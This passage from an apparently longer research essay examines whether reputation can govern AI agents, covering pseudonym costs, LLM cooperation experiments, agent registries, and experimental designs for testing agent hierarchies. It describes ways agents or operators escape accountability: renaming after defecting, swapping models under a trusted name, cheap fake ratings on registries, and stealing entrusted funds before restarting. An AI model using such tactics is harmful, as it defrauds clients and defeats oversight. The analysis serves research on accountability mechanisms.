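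If *c* = 1 and *b* = 4, a helper gains 3, and helping is better than selfishness only if *q*, the chance that a partner knows an agent's record, exceeds 0.25. A selfish agent gains 2 if partners know its record half the time, but 3.6 if they know it a tenth of the time. If agents look up their partner's name in 80% of meetings, a selfish agent that keeps its name has a *q* of 0.8. If it changes its name so often that only a quarter of its meetings happen under a name with a bad record, *q* falls to 0.2 and it gains 3.2, which is more than it would gain by helping.

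Nowak's rule concerns natural selection, in which those with higher payoffs leave more offspring. It applies to AI agents only if something has a similar effect, such as operators dropping agents that earn little or agents planning for future payoffs. The simplest version also ignores mistakes. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, judging partners only by whether they helped in the past doesn't keep cooperation stable when people sometimes fail to help by accident, but theorists have found eight more complex norms that can keep it stable despite such mistakes.

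The calculation also assumes that agents help strangers. A group can make renaming much less attractive by treating strangers badly.

### What cheap names cost

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation is possible when anyone can get a new name for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 and the other gets 2. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

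If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who defected in the previous round, and the average payoff is 1, the maximum. If players can change names at will, a defector can come back as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop all cooperation after a single defection, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier solution is to make newcomers pay their dues. Newcomers cooperate with veterans, and veterans exploit them some of the time, so that starting again costs as much as a defection gains. The average payoff is then

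1 − α/(2 − α)

If α is 0.1, players stay for ten rounds on average. Veterans have to exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings to deter renaming, and the average payoff is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where mistakes are rare but do happen, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. Easy renaming therefore reduces the gains from cooperation by about 5% in this example. Hu and colleagues overstate the result when they write that cooperation "collapses".

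The dues also amount to a ranking by seniority. Newcomers yield to veterans, everyone can tell them apart by the history attached to each name, and the pattern lasts from round to round. So renaming can give a group a reason to create ranks, even though it should make them harder to sustain. Incentives alone could produce this ranking, even among agents that had never read about fraternity initiations. The veterans' position is closer to dominance than to prestige, because newcomers accept poor treatment to avoid something worse.

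The model fits some AI agents badly. The proof covers values of α below 0.3, meaning players that stay for more than about three rounds on average, but many agents do one task and stop. Each player in the model also has only one name at a time, but an operator with a thousand copies could keep spare names, build up their histories by having them deal with one another, and never have to appear as a newcomer.

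One remedy Friedman and Resnick considered was an entry fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich players could keep poor ones out. They preferred a certificate that a trusted intermediary issues only once to each person in a given community, using encryption so that even the intermediary doesn't know which name the person chose. This works because the intermediary can count people, but with AI agents it would have to decide what counts as one agent.

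### Eight conditions for reputation

Hu and colleagues argue that the ease of taking a new name is only part of the problem. They describe reputation as a loop in which others observe a party's conduct, rate it, and give or withhold work accordingly, and the party then adjusts its conduct. They list eight conditions for this loop to work and four features of language-model agents that they say violate those conditions.

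An AI agent is easy to copy and replace, and its operator can also change its model, prompt, tools or memory while keeping its name. Its persona can change too, because the model plays whatever character the prompt describes and can drift away from it in a long conversation. Using a model doesn't change its weights (the numbers it learned in training), so anything the agent learns from a punishment is kept only in its notes and is lost if they are deleted.

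| Condition | What it requires | Features said to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The party that earned the rating is still there | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Fluid persona, replaceable parts |
| Iteration | The same parties keep interacting | Fluid persona, replaceable parts |
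| Observability | Others see conduct or get reliable reports | Fluid persona, replaceable parts |
| Memory | Both the party and the community keep records | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation is costly to the party | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Social learning | Others learn from what happens to the party | Detachable memory, easy copying |

These features give operators several ways to cheat. An operator can earn a good rating with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one under the same name, or delete an agent with a bad rating and start an identical one. A rival can imitate a trusted agent closely enough to benefit from its reputation. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation can't govern such agents, and that people should constrain and monitor them in advance instead of rating them afterwards.

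Companies are a counterexample, since they have no bodies and replace their staff but still have reputations. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation depends on people who suffer when it falls, such as shareholders and executives. But an agent's owner can suffer in the same way. Hu and colleagues accept that today's commercial services have identifiable operators who can bear the consequences. They are concerned about long chains of delegation, where the person blamed has little control, and about agents that have no owner. The company counterexample therefore holds for today's commercial services, even if it fails in those other cases.

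Another objection is that models are becoming more consistent and may eventually learn from experience. Hu and colleagues answer that a consistent model can still be swapped or copied, and that continual learning would make an agent's past a worse guide to its future. The point about learning is less convincing, because people also learn continually, and a person's reputation remains useful as long as the person changes slowly.

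Their condition about sanctions also seems too strong. They argue that a bad reputation has to hurt, and cite research linking social exclusion to a brain region involved in physical pain. But the loop only requires a party to act differently when its record affects what it will get. A chess program protects its queen even though losing it doesn't hurt. Experiments can test whether language models protect their records in this way.

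### Experiments with language models

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents interacted in pairs, and no pair met twice. One agent, the donor, could give up some of its own payoff to give the other, the recipient, a larger benefit. The agents were prompted to pursue their own long-term interest. In some versions, the recipient then posted a public message judging the donor, in one of five tones.

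Without gossip messages, none of the four reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) ever helped. With the messages, they helped in 69%, 73%, 98% and 100% of rounds. When the game had a known last round, they mostly refused to help even with gossip, as game theory predicts. The models that cooperated wrote that a good reputation would bring them help later. This is good evidence that agents can respond to a threat to their reputation without a change to their weights. However, the researchers gave them a lasting memory and a shared log of gossip, which an operator could leave out or erase.

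The gossip also remained useful despite some abuse. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that never helped, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, these two earned less than the other agents, who compared the gossip with their own experience.

Reputation did little to rank the agents that cooperated, though. Earnings were nearly equal in the groups of reasoning models, with a Gini coefficient of at most 0.08. A reputation for helping can only get so good, and once every agent reaches that limit, reputation no longer ranks them. It separates members in good standing from outcasts, which is a much flatter hierarchy than a pecking order.

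In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had each agent describe its peers' reputations in words, score them from −1 to 1, pass on gossip and choose whom to keep dealing with. Cooperation broke down without this system, but with it agents in good standing formed tight clusters and cut off exploiters. The agents also preferred to share positive gossip, which fits the rarity of downvotes on Moltbook.

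The clusters are closer to a social ranking because agents chose whom to associate with. But the prompts told agents to form reputations and use these to choose connections, so much of the structure came from the design. Hu and colleagues add that the agents kept their identities and configurations throughout, so the experiment shows only that reputation works under those conditions.

A larger comparison, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found weaker effects. It tested six models in four games where acting selfishly benefits a player in a single round. On its scale, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

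| What the agents had | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single round, no record | 7% |
| Changing partners, with each partner's recent record | 32% |
| The same, plus the records of the partner's earlier partners | 23% |
| The same partner every round | 59% |

The extra records should have helped, because they can show whether a partner defected out of selfishness or to punish a cheat. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models, like people, may do better with simple rules.

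Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, so a bad record had consequences. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. This is the opposite of a system in which newcomers must earn good treatment by building a record. The comparison is imperfect, because partners had no history only in the first round, when agents may simply have been friendlier. Still, there is no sign that a good record brought any privilege.

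Reputation may have worked better in Zhu and colleagues' experiment because the agents' judgements were verbal. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed on what the numbers meant, and several models did worse even with that agreement. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the games and models also differed.

None of these games let an agent escape a bad record by taking a new name. They show that language models can use reputation, but not that reputation would still work if agents could easily change their names.

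### Logs and registries

Outside the laboratory, an agent's record can persist from one run to the next in its own notes or in a shared log of what it did. A cryptographic signature, like those on OpenAI's message board in July 2026, can tie new messages to the sender of earlier ones. Registries also store other parties' ratings of an agent.

The most closely studied registry standard is ERC-8004, which has run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026 and on two others since February. It gives each agent an identity and lets clients publish ratings of the agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines all the registrations and ratings up to May 13.

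| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without valid ratings after removing these reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

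Most of these "agents" are placeholders, and many of the ratings are probably fake. The software stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can do so from another account. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that a single top rating was enough to raise the median rated agent above a typical trust threshold of 90 on each blockchain. Owners can also sell an agent's identity, which is a token, so a buyer can acquire a good record without earning it.

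Better software can't remove this problem completely. Hu and colleagues cite a 2005 proof that no useful reputation score can both treat all accounts alike and be immune to fake ones. But a system can limit the damage. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes one that pools ratings of the same agent, gives old ratings less weight and limits how far manipulation can move a score. In a field study of 5,000 agents, its scoring guide distinguished between agents, which is a much easier task than resisting a determined forger.

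Even an honestly earned reputation can tempt an agent to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep earning fees or steal what clients have entrusted to it and start again. Suppose the agent handles $1,000 of business per period, earns a 5% fee and could steal 60%, and that starting again costs $50. Theft then nets $550, compared with a $50 fee, and the extra $500 equals ten periods of fees. For an agent that handles only $100, theft nets $10 instead of $5, and the extra $5 equals one period of fees.

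The agent that others trust most therefore has the most to gain from betraying them, though it also has the most future business to lose. This calculation leaves out the cost of good work and whatever the agent earns after restarting. A deposit can make betrayal less profitable. If the larger agent had to put down $500 and lost it by stealing, theft would net $50, no more than it earns in an honest period. But deposits also tie up honest agents' money and favour agents with rich owners.

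Agent Name Service links each agent to a web domain that its operator controls, gives each version its own name and records every registration in a public log, according to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*. Clients could then see whether an agent's ratings were earned by a different version. An operator could presumably still change a prompt without declaring a new version, and the published specifications are drafts, according to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*. The service establishes only who an agent is, so others still have to judge whether it deserves trust.

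### What the rank would belong to

A person's rank belongs to one body with one history, but an AI agent's rank could belong to a running copy, a model, an account or an owner. Each of these would produce a different hierarchy.

Rank is most like a person's when it belongs to a running copy, because the copy has a single continuous history. The coordinator on OpenAI's message board had this kind of rank, which ended when the run did. A second copy of the same model would not have shared that rank, even though it would have had the same abilities.

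If rank belonged to the model, every copy would share it, much as all cars of one brand share the brand's reputation. The ranking would have few levels, because most agent products rely on just three families of models, according to an index cited by Hu and colleagues. It also couldn't rank agents within a team if they all ran on the same model.

Most existing systems, including Moltbook with its karma scores, rank accounts. An account can outlast any copy, and an operator can run many copies under it at once. A highly ranked account could therefore take part in a thousand conversations at the same time, which no human leader can do. An identical copy under a new account would start at the bottom, so rank would be a poor measure of ability.

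*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity link its operator, model version, payment account, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. This would make an account's rank more meaningful, but someone would have to decide how much an agent can change before its record starts again. Restarting the record after every small update would prevent any agent from building a long one, but ignoring small updates could allow them to accumulate until the rating no longer describes the current agent.

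Owners are the hardest of the four to copy or replace, and they lose money when a reputation falls. Several projects try to make them visible. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that Cerf, one of the internet's founders, has joined a project to show who stands behind an agent. PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent* reports that the company Proof has launched a protocol that lets a website ask an agent to prove whom it represents and what that person approved. Owners may not have to reveal their names. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that people still care about esteem under a pseudonym, although they can reduce the effects of a bad reputation by changing pseudonyms.

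Agents may not settle on whether they are one running copy, the model's weights, a persona or the whole system. Hu and colleagues report experiments by Douglas and others in which changing what an agent took itself to be altered its behaviour as much as changing its goals did. An operator's prompt could therefore influence whose reputation an agent tries to protect.

Whether rank belongs to copies, roles or accounts will probably depend on the setting. In one operator's team, all the agents have the same owner and often the same model, so only running copies or named roles can differ in rank. Among strangers who trade, rank is more likely to belong to accounts backed by an identifiable owner or a deposit, because someone has something to lose. A large bank's new agent might then receive deference on its first day, as an ambassador from a powerful country does, and the agents' ranking would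 largely reproduce their owners' existing one.

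## How to test where an agent hierarchy comes from

A researcher has to establish that a group of agents has a ranking before asking why it has one. This is difficult in small groups, because four members, for example, often form a perfect ranking by chance.

### Measuring a ranking

Landau (1951), in *On Dominance Relations and the Structure of Animal Societies*, introduced an index of how close a group comes to a single unbroken line, and biologists still use it. For a group of *n* members,

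*h* = 12/(*n*³ − *n*) × Σ(*v*ᵢ − (*n* − 1)/2)²

Here *v*ᵢ is the number of others that member *i* outranks, and (*n* − 1)/2 is the average *v*ᵢ. The index is 1 if the members can be ranked so that each outranks everyone below it, and 0 if they all outrank the same number of others.

In a group of four, each agent outranks 1.5 others on average, and the formula multiplies the sum of the squared differences from that average by 12/60, or 0.2. If A outranks three others, B two, C one and D none, the squared differences add up to 5, so *h* is 1. If two agents outrank two others each and the remaining two outrank one each, the squared differences add up to 1, so *h* is 0.2.

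Now suppose a coin toss settles each of the six pairs. The 64 possible results are equally likely and produce only four sets of scores.

| Number of others each agent outranks | *h* | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 12.5% |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0.6 | 12.5% |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 37.5% |

The average is 0.6, which agrees with Landau's general result of 3/(*n* + 1) for equally able members. Larger groups give a better test because a perfect line is less likely to arise by chance. The formula in Chase and Lindquist gives a probability of 11.7% for five members, 2.2% for six and about 0.015% for eight.

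*socialh*, a paper on software for ranking farm animals, gives 0.9 as the usual linearity threshold for calling a hierarchy strongly linear. Among four agents, only a perfect line exceeds 0.9, and deciding each pair by coin toss would produce a perfect line more than a third of the time. A researcher who tested separate groups of four would need perfect lines in four out of four groups to bring the probability of a chance result below 5%.

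An informal report from 2026 describes four language models that had formed a hierarchy in a group chat by the second day. The report does not rule out chance or design as the cause. Even if one agent in each of the six pairs clearly outranked the other and the results formed a consistent ranking from first to last, deciding each pair by coin toss would produce such a ranking three times in eight. The agents also had assigned personalities and roles, so whoever set up the chat may have settled the order in advance.

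The second day is also an arbitrary time to check for a hierarchy. Chase and Lindquist describe a group of four hens that switched between a linear and a non-linear hierarchy five times on the first day of observation and four times on the second. Across 14 such groups, a cycle among three hens lasted about five interactions on average, while an unbroken order lasted about 54. A researcher should therefore record the whole conversation and report how much of the time the order held.

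*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) has a similar design problem. Its agents had four different roles, could follow one another, and saw scores and a ranking. Some agents came to lead the others, though the leaders could change with the subject. The paper raises the possibility that the scores and ranking produced this "proto-hierarchy", and proposes a run without visible scores and a comparison with a single agent that has no separate roles.

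### What the index misses

Many agent teams have one lead and a number of equals, and Landau's index is a poor measure of this arrangement. Suppose A outranks B, C and D, who defer to one another equally often. If each tie counts as half a win, the scores are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and *h* is 0.6, the same as the average if coin tosses decided every pair, even though A clearly ranks first. A researcher should therefore also report how far the top agent stands out from the rest.

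The same scores can arise if B, C and D never met one another. De Vries (1995) showed in *An improved test of linearity in dominance hierarchies* that counting each unknown pair as half a win for each agent makes the index systematically too low. If coin tosses decide the three missing pairs instead, six of the eight possible results are unbroken lines and two contain a cycle, so *h* averages 0.9. A log of agents' messages therefore has to distinguish pairs that yielded to each other equally from pairs that never met.

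Landau's index also doesn't measure how one-sided each relationship is. An agent that gets its way in 51 of 100 disagreements counts as outranking its partner just as much as one that gets its way in all 100, so a group could have a perfectly linear hierarchy even if each agent got its way only slightly more often than those it outranked. Biologists measure one-sidedness separately as steepness, which *A framework to evaluate whether to pool or separate behaviors* (2020) describes as the likelihood of winning against a neighbour in rank.

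Researchers can estimate how much of a pattern is due to chance by randomising the recorded outcomes. *Social dominance and cooperation in female vampire bats* randomised the direction of the recorded contests 5,000 times and compared the results with the real group. The same procedure would work on a list of which agent gave way to which. It is fairer than picking one winner per pair at random, because it takes account of how often each pair met.

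### A baseline group

Chase and Lindquist point out that quite different processes can generate the same hierarchy, so inferring the cause from the final ranking is unreliable. Researchers have to change the possible causes and see whether the ranking changes too.

A test could start with six copies of one model that have neutral names, a memory of earlier rounds and a shared discussion board. In each of 100 rounds, the researcher pairs them up and gives each pair a question. Both agents answer, see each other's answers and then give a final answer. The researcher later reveals the correct answer, and each agent scores a point if its final answer was right. There are no titles, shortages or public counts, and a higher rank brings no reward.

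Every agent meets every other once every five rounds, so in 100 rounds each of the 15 pairs meets 20 times. Only disagreements count, and if a pair disagrees in half of its meetings, the researcher has just ten chances to see who yields. If exactly one agent yields each time and both are equally likely to do so, the pair will split five to five only about a quarter of the time. Requiring a split of at least 8 to 2 before saying that one outranks the other would still mislabel about 11% of equal pairs.

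Counting who yielded is better than counting titles, because agents produce titles very easily. Dochkina reports 5,006 unique role names from eight agents. Counting who yielded also avoids relying on another model's opinion of who was in charge. Where researchers need to interpret conversations, *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) offers a reasonable procedure. It used two judges from different model families to code 13,786 messages, and checked the judges against human coders.

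The researcher should also test each agent alone, with prepared answers in place of a partner's. If an agent always gives way in this test, no social explanation is needed when it does the same in a group. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify a model's individual biases, create new ones or overturn its preferences, and that group size matters. The researcher should therefore run the experiment with several group sizes, since a result for six agents may not hold for sixty.

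### Changing one factor at a time

The baseline group has little use for a ranking because its members are equally able and don't compete. A stable hierarchy there would therefore be evidence for the imitation explanation, although a lucky run of correct answers could give the others some reason to follow one agent. Researchers can then change one factor at a time, and the three explanations predict different results.

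| Change to the baseline | Incentive explanation | Imitation explanation | Design explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call one agent "team leader" | Little effect, unless agents need a signal for who should yield, and then any badge will do | Others defer to the leader, and more than they would to a meaningless badge | A ranking appears with the label and vanishes without it |
| Show how often others have followed each agent | Agents use the count only if it predicts good answers | Agents follow high counts even when the counts are random | A ranking appears with the display and vanishes without it |
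| Make a useful resource scarce | The ranking strengthens if fighting is costly | The story told about the shortage matters more than the payoffs | The ranking follows the rule people wrote for sharing |
| Reshuffle names every round | Individual ranks disappear, leaving at most fighters and yielders | Agents still defer to a confident or senior manner | Ranks disappear unless the setting still displays them |
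| Give some agents a stronger model | Others learn to follow them where this pays | Others follow whoever sounds expert, right or wrong | No effect unless the setting displays or rewards ability |
| Use agents that learned nothing from human text | A ranking still forms where it pays | No ranking forms, or it lacks human details | A ranking forms only where people built it in |

Researchers can test role labels by comparing "team leader" with a label that implies no rank among humans, such as "blue". If both labels get other agents to defer equally often, the agents may just need some way to settle who yields. If only "team leader" does, they are probably drawing on what they learned about leaders. Researchers also have to measure deference itself, not just the quality of the group's work. Anthropic found that naming one agent CEO made little difference to the games its agents built, but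 a bad game doesn't show whether the others obeyed the CEO.

Popularity needs a similar comparison. The researcher can show some groups the true number of times others followed each agent, other groups random numbers under the same heading, and a third set of groups random numbers under an irrelevant heading such as "file number". If agents still follow those with high random popularity counts after having time to notice that the counts predict nothing, incentives would be hard to use as an explanation. If agents also follow those with high file numbers, that would suggest a general attraction to large numbers rather than imitation of the way humans follow famous people.

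To create scarcity, the researcher could give each pair of agents one search tool that helps with the question, and block it if both claim it. This conflict is much like the one in hawk-dove games. The researcher can then present the same payoffs with different stories, such as a famine or a busy printer. If the ranking changes with the story but not with the payoffs, the agents are probably following a human script about shortages.

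Reshuffling the agents' names tests whether an agent's rank depends on the others knowing its past. The researcher can still track every agent, but the agents can't track each other, so they can't defer to a particular individual unless notes or writing styles reveal who it is. To prevent that, the researcher would have to remove names from the notes and perhaps limit messages to a fixed format.

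*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* provides a design for testing the effect of capability. It gave 18 agents either the same skills or skills that differed by group, kept everything else constant, and matched the random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Each version ran five times, which is enough to detect only very consistent effects. Chance alone would make all five runs of either version score higher than all five of the other in about one in 126 experiments. The agents also belonged to two families and a self-interested group, so they had a social structure before the runs began.

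Differences in ability wouldn't necessarily explain a perfect ranking. Landau calculated that they usually produce a nearly perfect ranking only if unreasonably small differences decide who dominates whom. Such a ranking is even less likely if dominance depends on several separate abilities, as it might when one agent is better at arithmetic and another at searching. Landau concluded that social factors, such as a history of dominance, might be important in hens. If agents of only slightly different ability formed a perfect ranking every time, a researcher would have the same reason to look at their history.

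Excluding human text, testing these changes requires the baseline and five altered versions. At 35 runs each, that is 210 runs, about the same as the 208 completed in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*. Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that occur only in combination. For example, scarcity might produce ranks only among agents that recognise one another. Testing every combination of the five factors would take 32 versions and 1,120 runs, so it makes sense to start with the pairs that theory suggests interact.

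### Names, order and repeated starts

Speaking order alone can create a perfect hierarchy. If every agent defers to those that spoke before it, six agents form a strict ranking with an *h* of 1, and a different order would produce a different ranking. Names can have a similar effect because models respond more favorably to some than to others. Six runs are enough to put every name in every speaking position once. If an agent's rank changes with its name or speaking position, the rank comes from that name or position.

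*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* acknowledges that it didn't control for an agent's place in the prompt sequence, its position on the shared canvas, or the phrasing of its prompt. Any of these could have influenced which agents led.

Hiding the names completely is a stronger check. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) removed the labels showing which agent gave each answer, so agents had to judge the content. This generally reduced harmful answer changes more than helpful ones. The distortions from identity also grew over longer debates and could compound with more peers, so a short test may miss part of the effect. Vijjini and colleagues, however, found no such growth in the influence of job titles.

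Running the same group again from the start shows how much of the order was luck. Chase and Lindquist describe experiments that did this with cichlid fish. The same fish dominated both times in 94% of isolated pairs, but in only 75% of pairs within groups of four. Chance alone would give 50%, so both the fish's own qualities and events within the group seem to have mattered.

Researchers can erase AI agents' memories instantly and repeat the test hundreds of times. If the agents are identical and their names are shuffled, any two should rank in the same order in close to 50% of repeat runs. A much higher figure would mean that something in the set-up still distinguished them.

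With agents, unlike with fish, researchers can also save a group after 50 rounds and rerun the remaining 50 many times from that point. If the same agent ends up on top in nearly every run, the order was already settled by round 50. Repeating the test from earlier points would show when the order settled, and reading the messages from that stage might show why.

To compare the order across runs, the researcher needs a score for each agent as well as an index for the group. One option is David's score, which *Self-organization and time-stability of social hierarchies* applies to mountain goats. An individual's score rises with the share of contests it wins against each opponent and falls with the share it loses. Wins count for more against opponents who often win, and losses count for more against opponents who often lose. The scores of 26 female goats changed very little over four summers.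 For agents, a contest would be a disagreement in which one yields.

### Testing who has the others' respect

The most direct test of status is to send the same request from different senders. Suppose a group has settled on an agent called Ada as its leader. The researcher saves the group's state, adds a message asking another agent to recheck a calculation, and runs the next step many times. The message comes from Ada in half the runs and from the lowest-ranked agent in the other half. The words are identical, so a difference in compliance must come from the sender's name and what the others associate with it.

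Detecting a small difference takes many trials. If agents comply with 60% of Ada's requests and 50% of the other agent's, the researcher needs about 390 trials per sender to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Saved states make this practical, but 780 restarts of one group are still evidence about only one group, so the test also has to use many groups. The researcher should tell the agents that refusing carries no penalty, because otherwise they might comply to avoid one.

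Experimenters can separate the leader from its position by giving its name to a fresh copy without its memory, or by letting the original agent keep its memory but continue under a new name. If the others defer to the fresh copy, the rank comes from the name and the record attached to it. If they come to defer to the renamed agent, it has earned the rank again through its conduct. If they choose a third agent, that would suggest the group mainly needs someone to coordinate it.

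The researcher can also learn from how the group behaves without any leader. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* reports that when an agent crashed, the others compensated without instructions, in ways that ranged from noting its absence to redistributing its tasks. But agents may redistribute the tasks of any missing member, whatever its rank, so the researcher should remove a low-ranked agent in other runs and compare the group's responses.

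The replacement also needs the same instructions as the old leader, because a leader's character can strongly affect how well a group does. In one set of results from *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), every group with a fixed prosocial leader survived, while every group with a fixed competitive leader failed after a single cycle. So if a group did worse under a competitive replacement, that wouldn't show that it had respected the old leader more.

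### Human groups on the same task

To learn whether the agents' hierarchy resembles a human one, researchers should have people do the same task under the same conditions. The people would type through the same interface, use the same neutral names and answer the same questions, without seeing or hearing one another. If researchers instead compared text-only agents with people in a meeting room, faces, voices and clothes could account for differences between the two hierarchies.

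The researcher can then compare linearity, steepness, how quickly an order forms and which kinds of members lead. Some differences will remain because people get tired, and a point may matter more or less to them than to a model trained to score well. The researcher also can't return a human group to its state at round 50.

A close match between agent and human hierarchies wouldn't prove imitation. Rachum and colleagues' Chicken Coop agents, for example, resembled hens in some respects without having learned anything from them. Matches in details that serve no purpose, such as using the same polite phrases toward superiors, would be stronger evidence of imitation. If the agents differed from people where their incentives differ, that would suggest the hierarchy came from incentives instead.

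### Removing human text

Learning from human text is the hardest factor to change. Agents trained only by reward, as in Chicken Coop, have no human text to imitate, but they also can't hold an open-ended conversation. If they and language models form different rankings, the cause could be the text or any other ability the simpler agents lack.

One test would be to train a language model on text without hierarchy, but such text would be hard to produce because rank appears in school stories, court records, family quarrels and even the choice between "tu" and "vous" in French. Filtering out such material would remove much of what a model needs to understand a conversation, and the remaining text would still contain exchanges in which one person asks and another decides. If the resulting model didn't form a hierarchy, the reason might only be that it was bad at working with others.

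One test could compare a model trained without text about status hierarchies with a second model trained without the same amount of other text about social life. If agents running on each model cooperated equally well, but only those running on the first formed no hierarchy, the missing text about hierarchies would be the likely reason. Both models would also need the same training to follow instructions, which might restore some of the deference that the filtering had removed.

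A cheaper test would be to alter what an existing model has learned. Researchers could train one copy on new stories in which trainees routinely overrule directors, and another on the same stories with directors overruling trainees. If the copies then ranked their colleagues in opposite ways on unrelated tasks, that would show that text alone can change how an agent ranks others, but not that the original training text had produced the hierarchies seen so far.

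### Settings that contradict human rank

Another substitute is to invent a setting in which following the human ranking leads to worse results. Suppose "directors" receive a clue that is right 55% of the time and "trainees" receive one that is right 80% of the time. The agents know everyone's title but have to learn from results whose clues are better. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always follows a director will get about 25 fewer answers right than one that always follows a trainee.

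Both the incentive and imitation explanations are consistent with agents preferring directors at first, because directors usually know more than trainees in human writing. The two explanations predict different behavior in later rounds. After 40 rounds, the trainees' clues should have been right about 32 times and the directors' about 22, so agents that respond to incentives should have begun to switch to the trainees. Agents that imitate human offices should keep deferring to the directors and do worse as a result.

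Agents might also fail to switch because they are poor at learning from the results. To check this, the researcher can run the same game with made-up titles, such as "orun" and "tal". If agents soon find the better source under those names but keep following directors, the human titles must be preventing the switch. The experiment should also include a version in which directors have the better clues, to make sure agents aren't avoiding authority just because the situation looks like a test.

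A different game could make a permanent leader bad for every agent, including the leader. Suppose two agents share a tool that gives 3 points to an agent that didn't use it in the previous round and 1 point to an agent that did. If they take turns, each averages 1.5 points per round. If one agent always uses the tool, it earns 1 point per round and the other earns nothing, so a ranking that gave one agent permanent control would benefit neither. But taking turns is also common in human text, so agents that took turns could still be imitating it.

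Groups of language models can create conventions they did not learn from text. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* (2025), from City St George's, a university in London, reports that agents settled on shared names for things and that their interactions could produce collective biases. A small committed group could also move the others toward a new name. A similar experiment could add two agents that always defer to any agent called an "orun", remove the two later, and see whether the others keep the custom. If they did, the custom would come from the group's own history, since "orun" has no human meaning.

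Made-up titles hide which members people would normally rank highest, but the agents have still learned from human text that groups have leaders. Researchers could test whether this matters by having language models and reward-trained agents play the same game, with numbered opponents and two buttons instead of conversation. If both formed the same ranking, human text wouldn't be necessary for it. Letting only the language models talk would then show how much the ranking changes once they can use what they learned from people.
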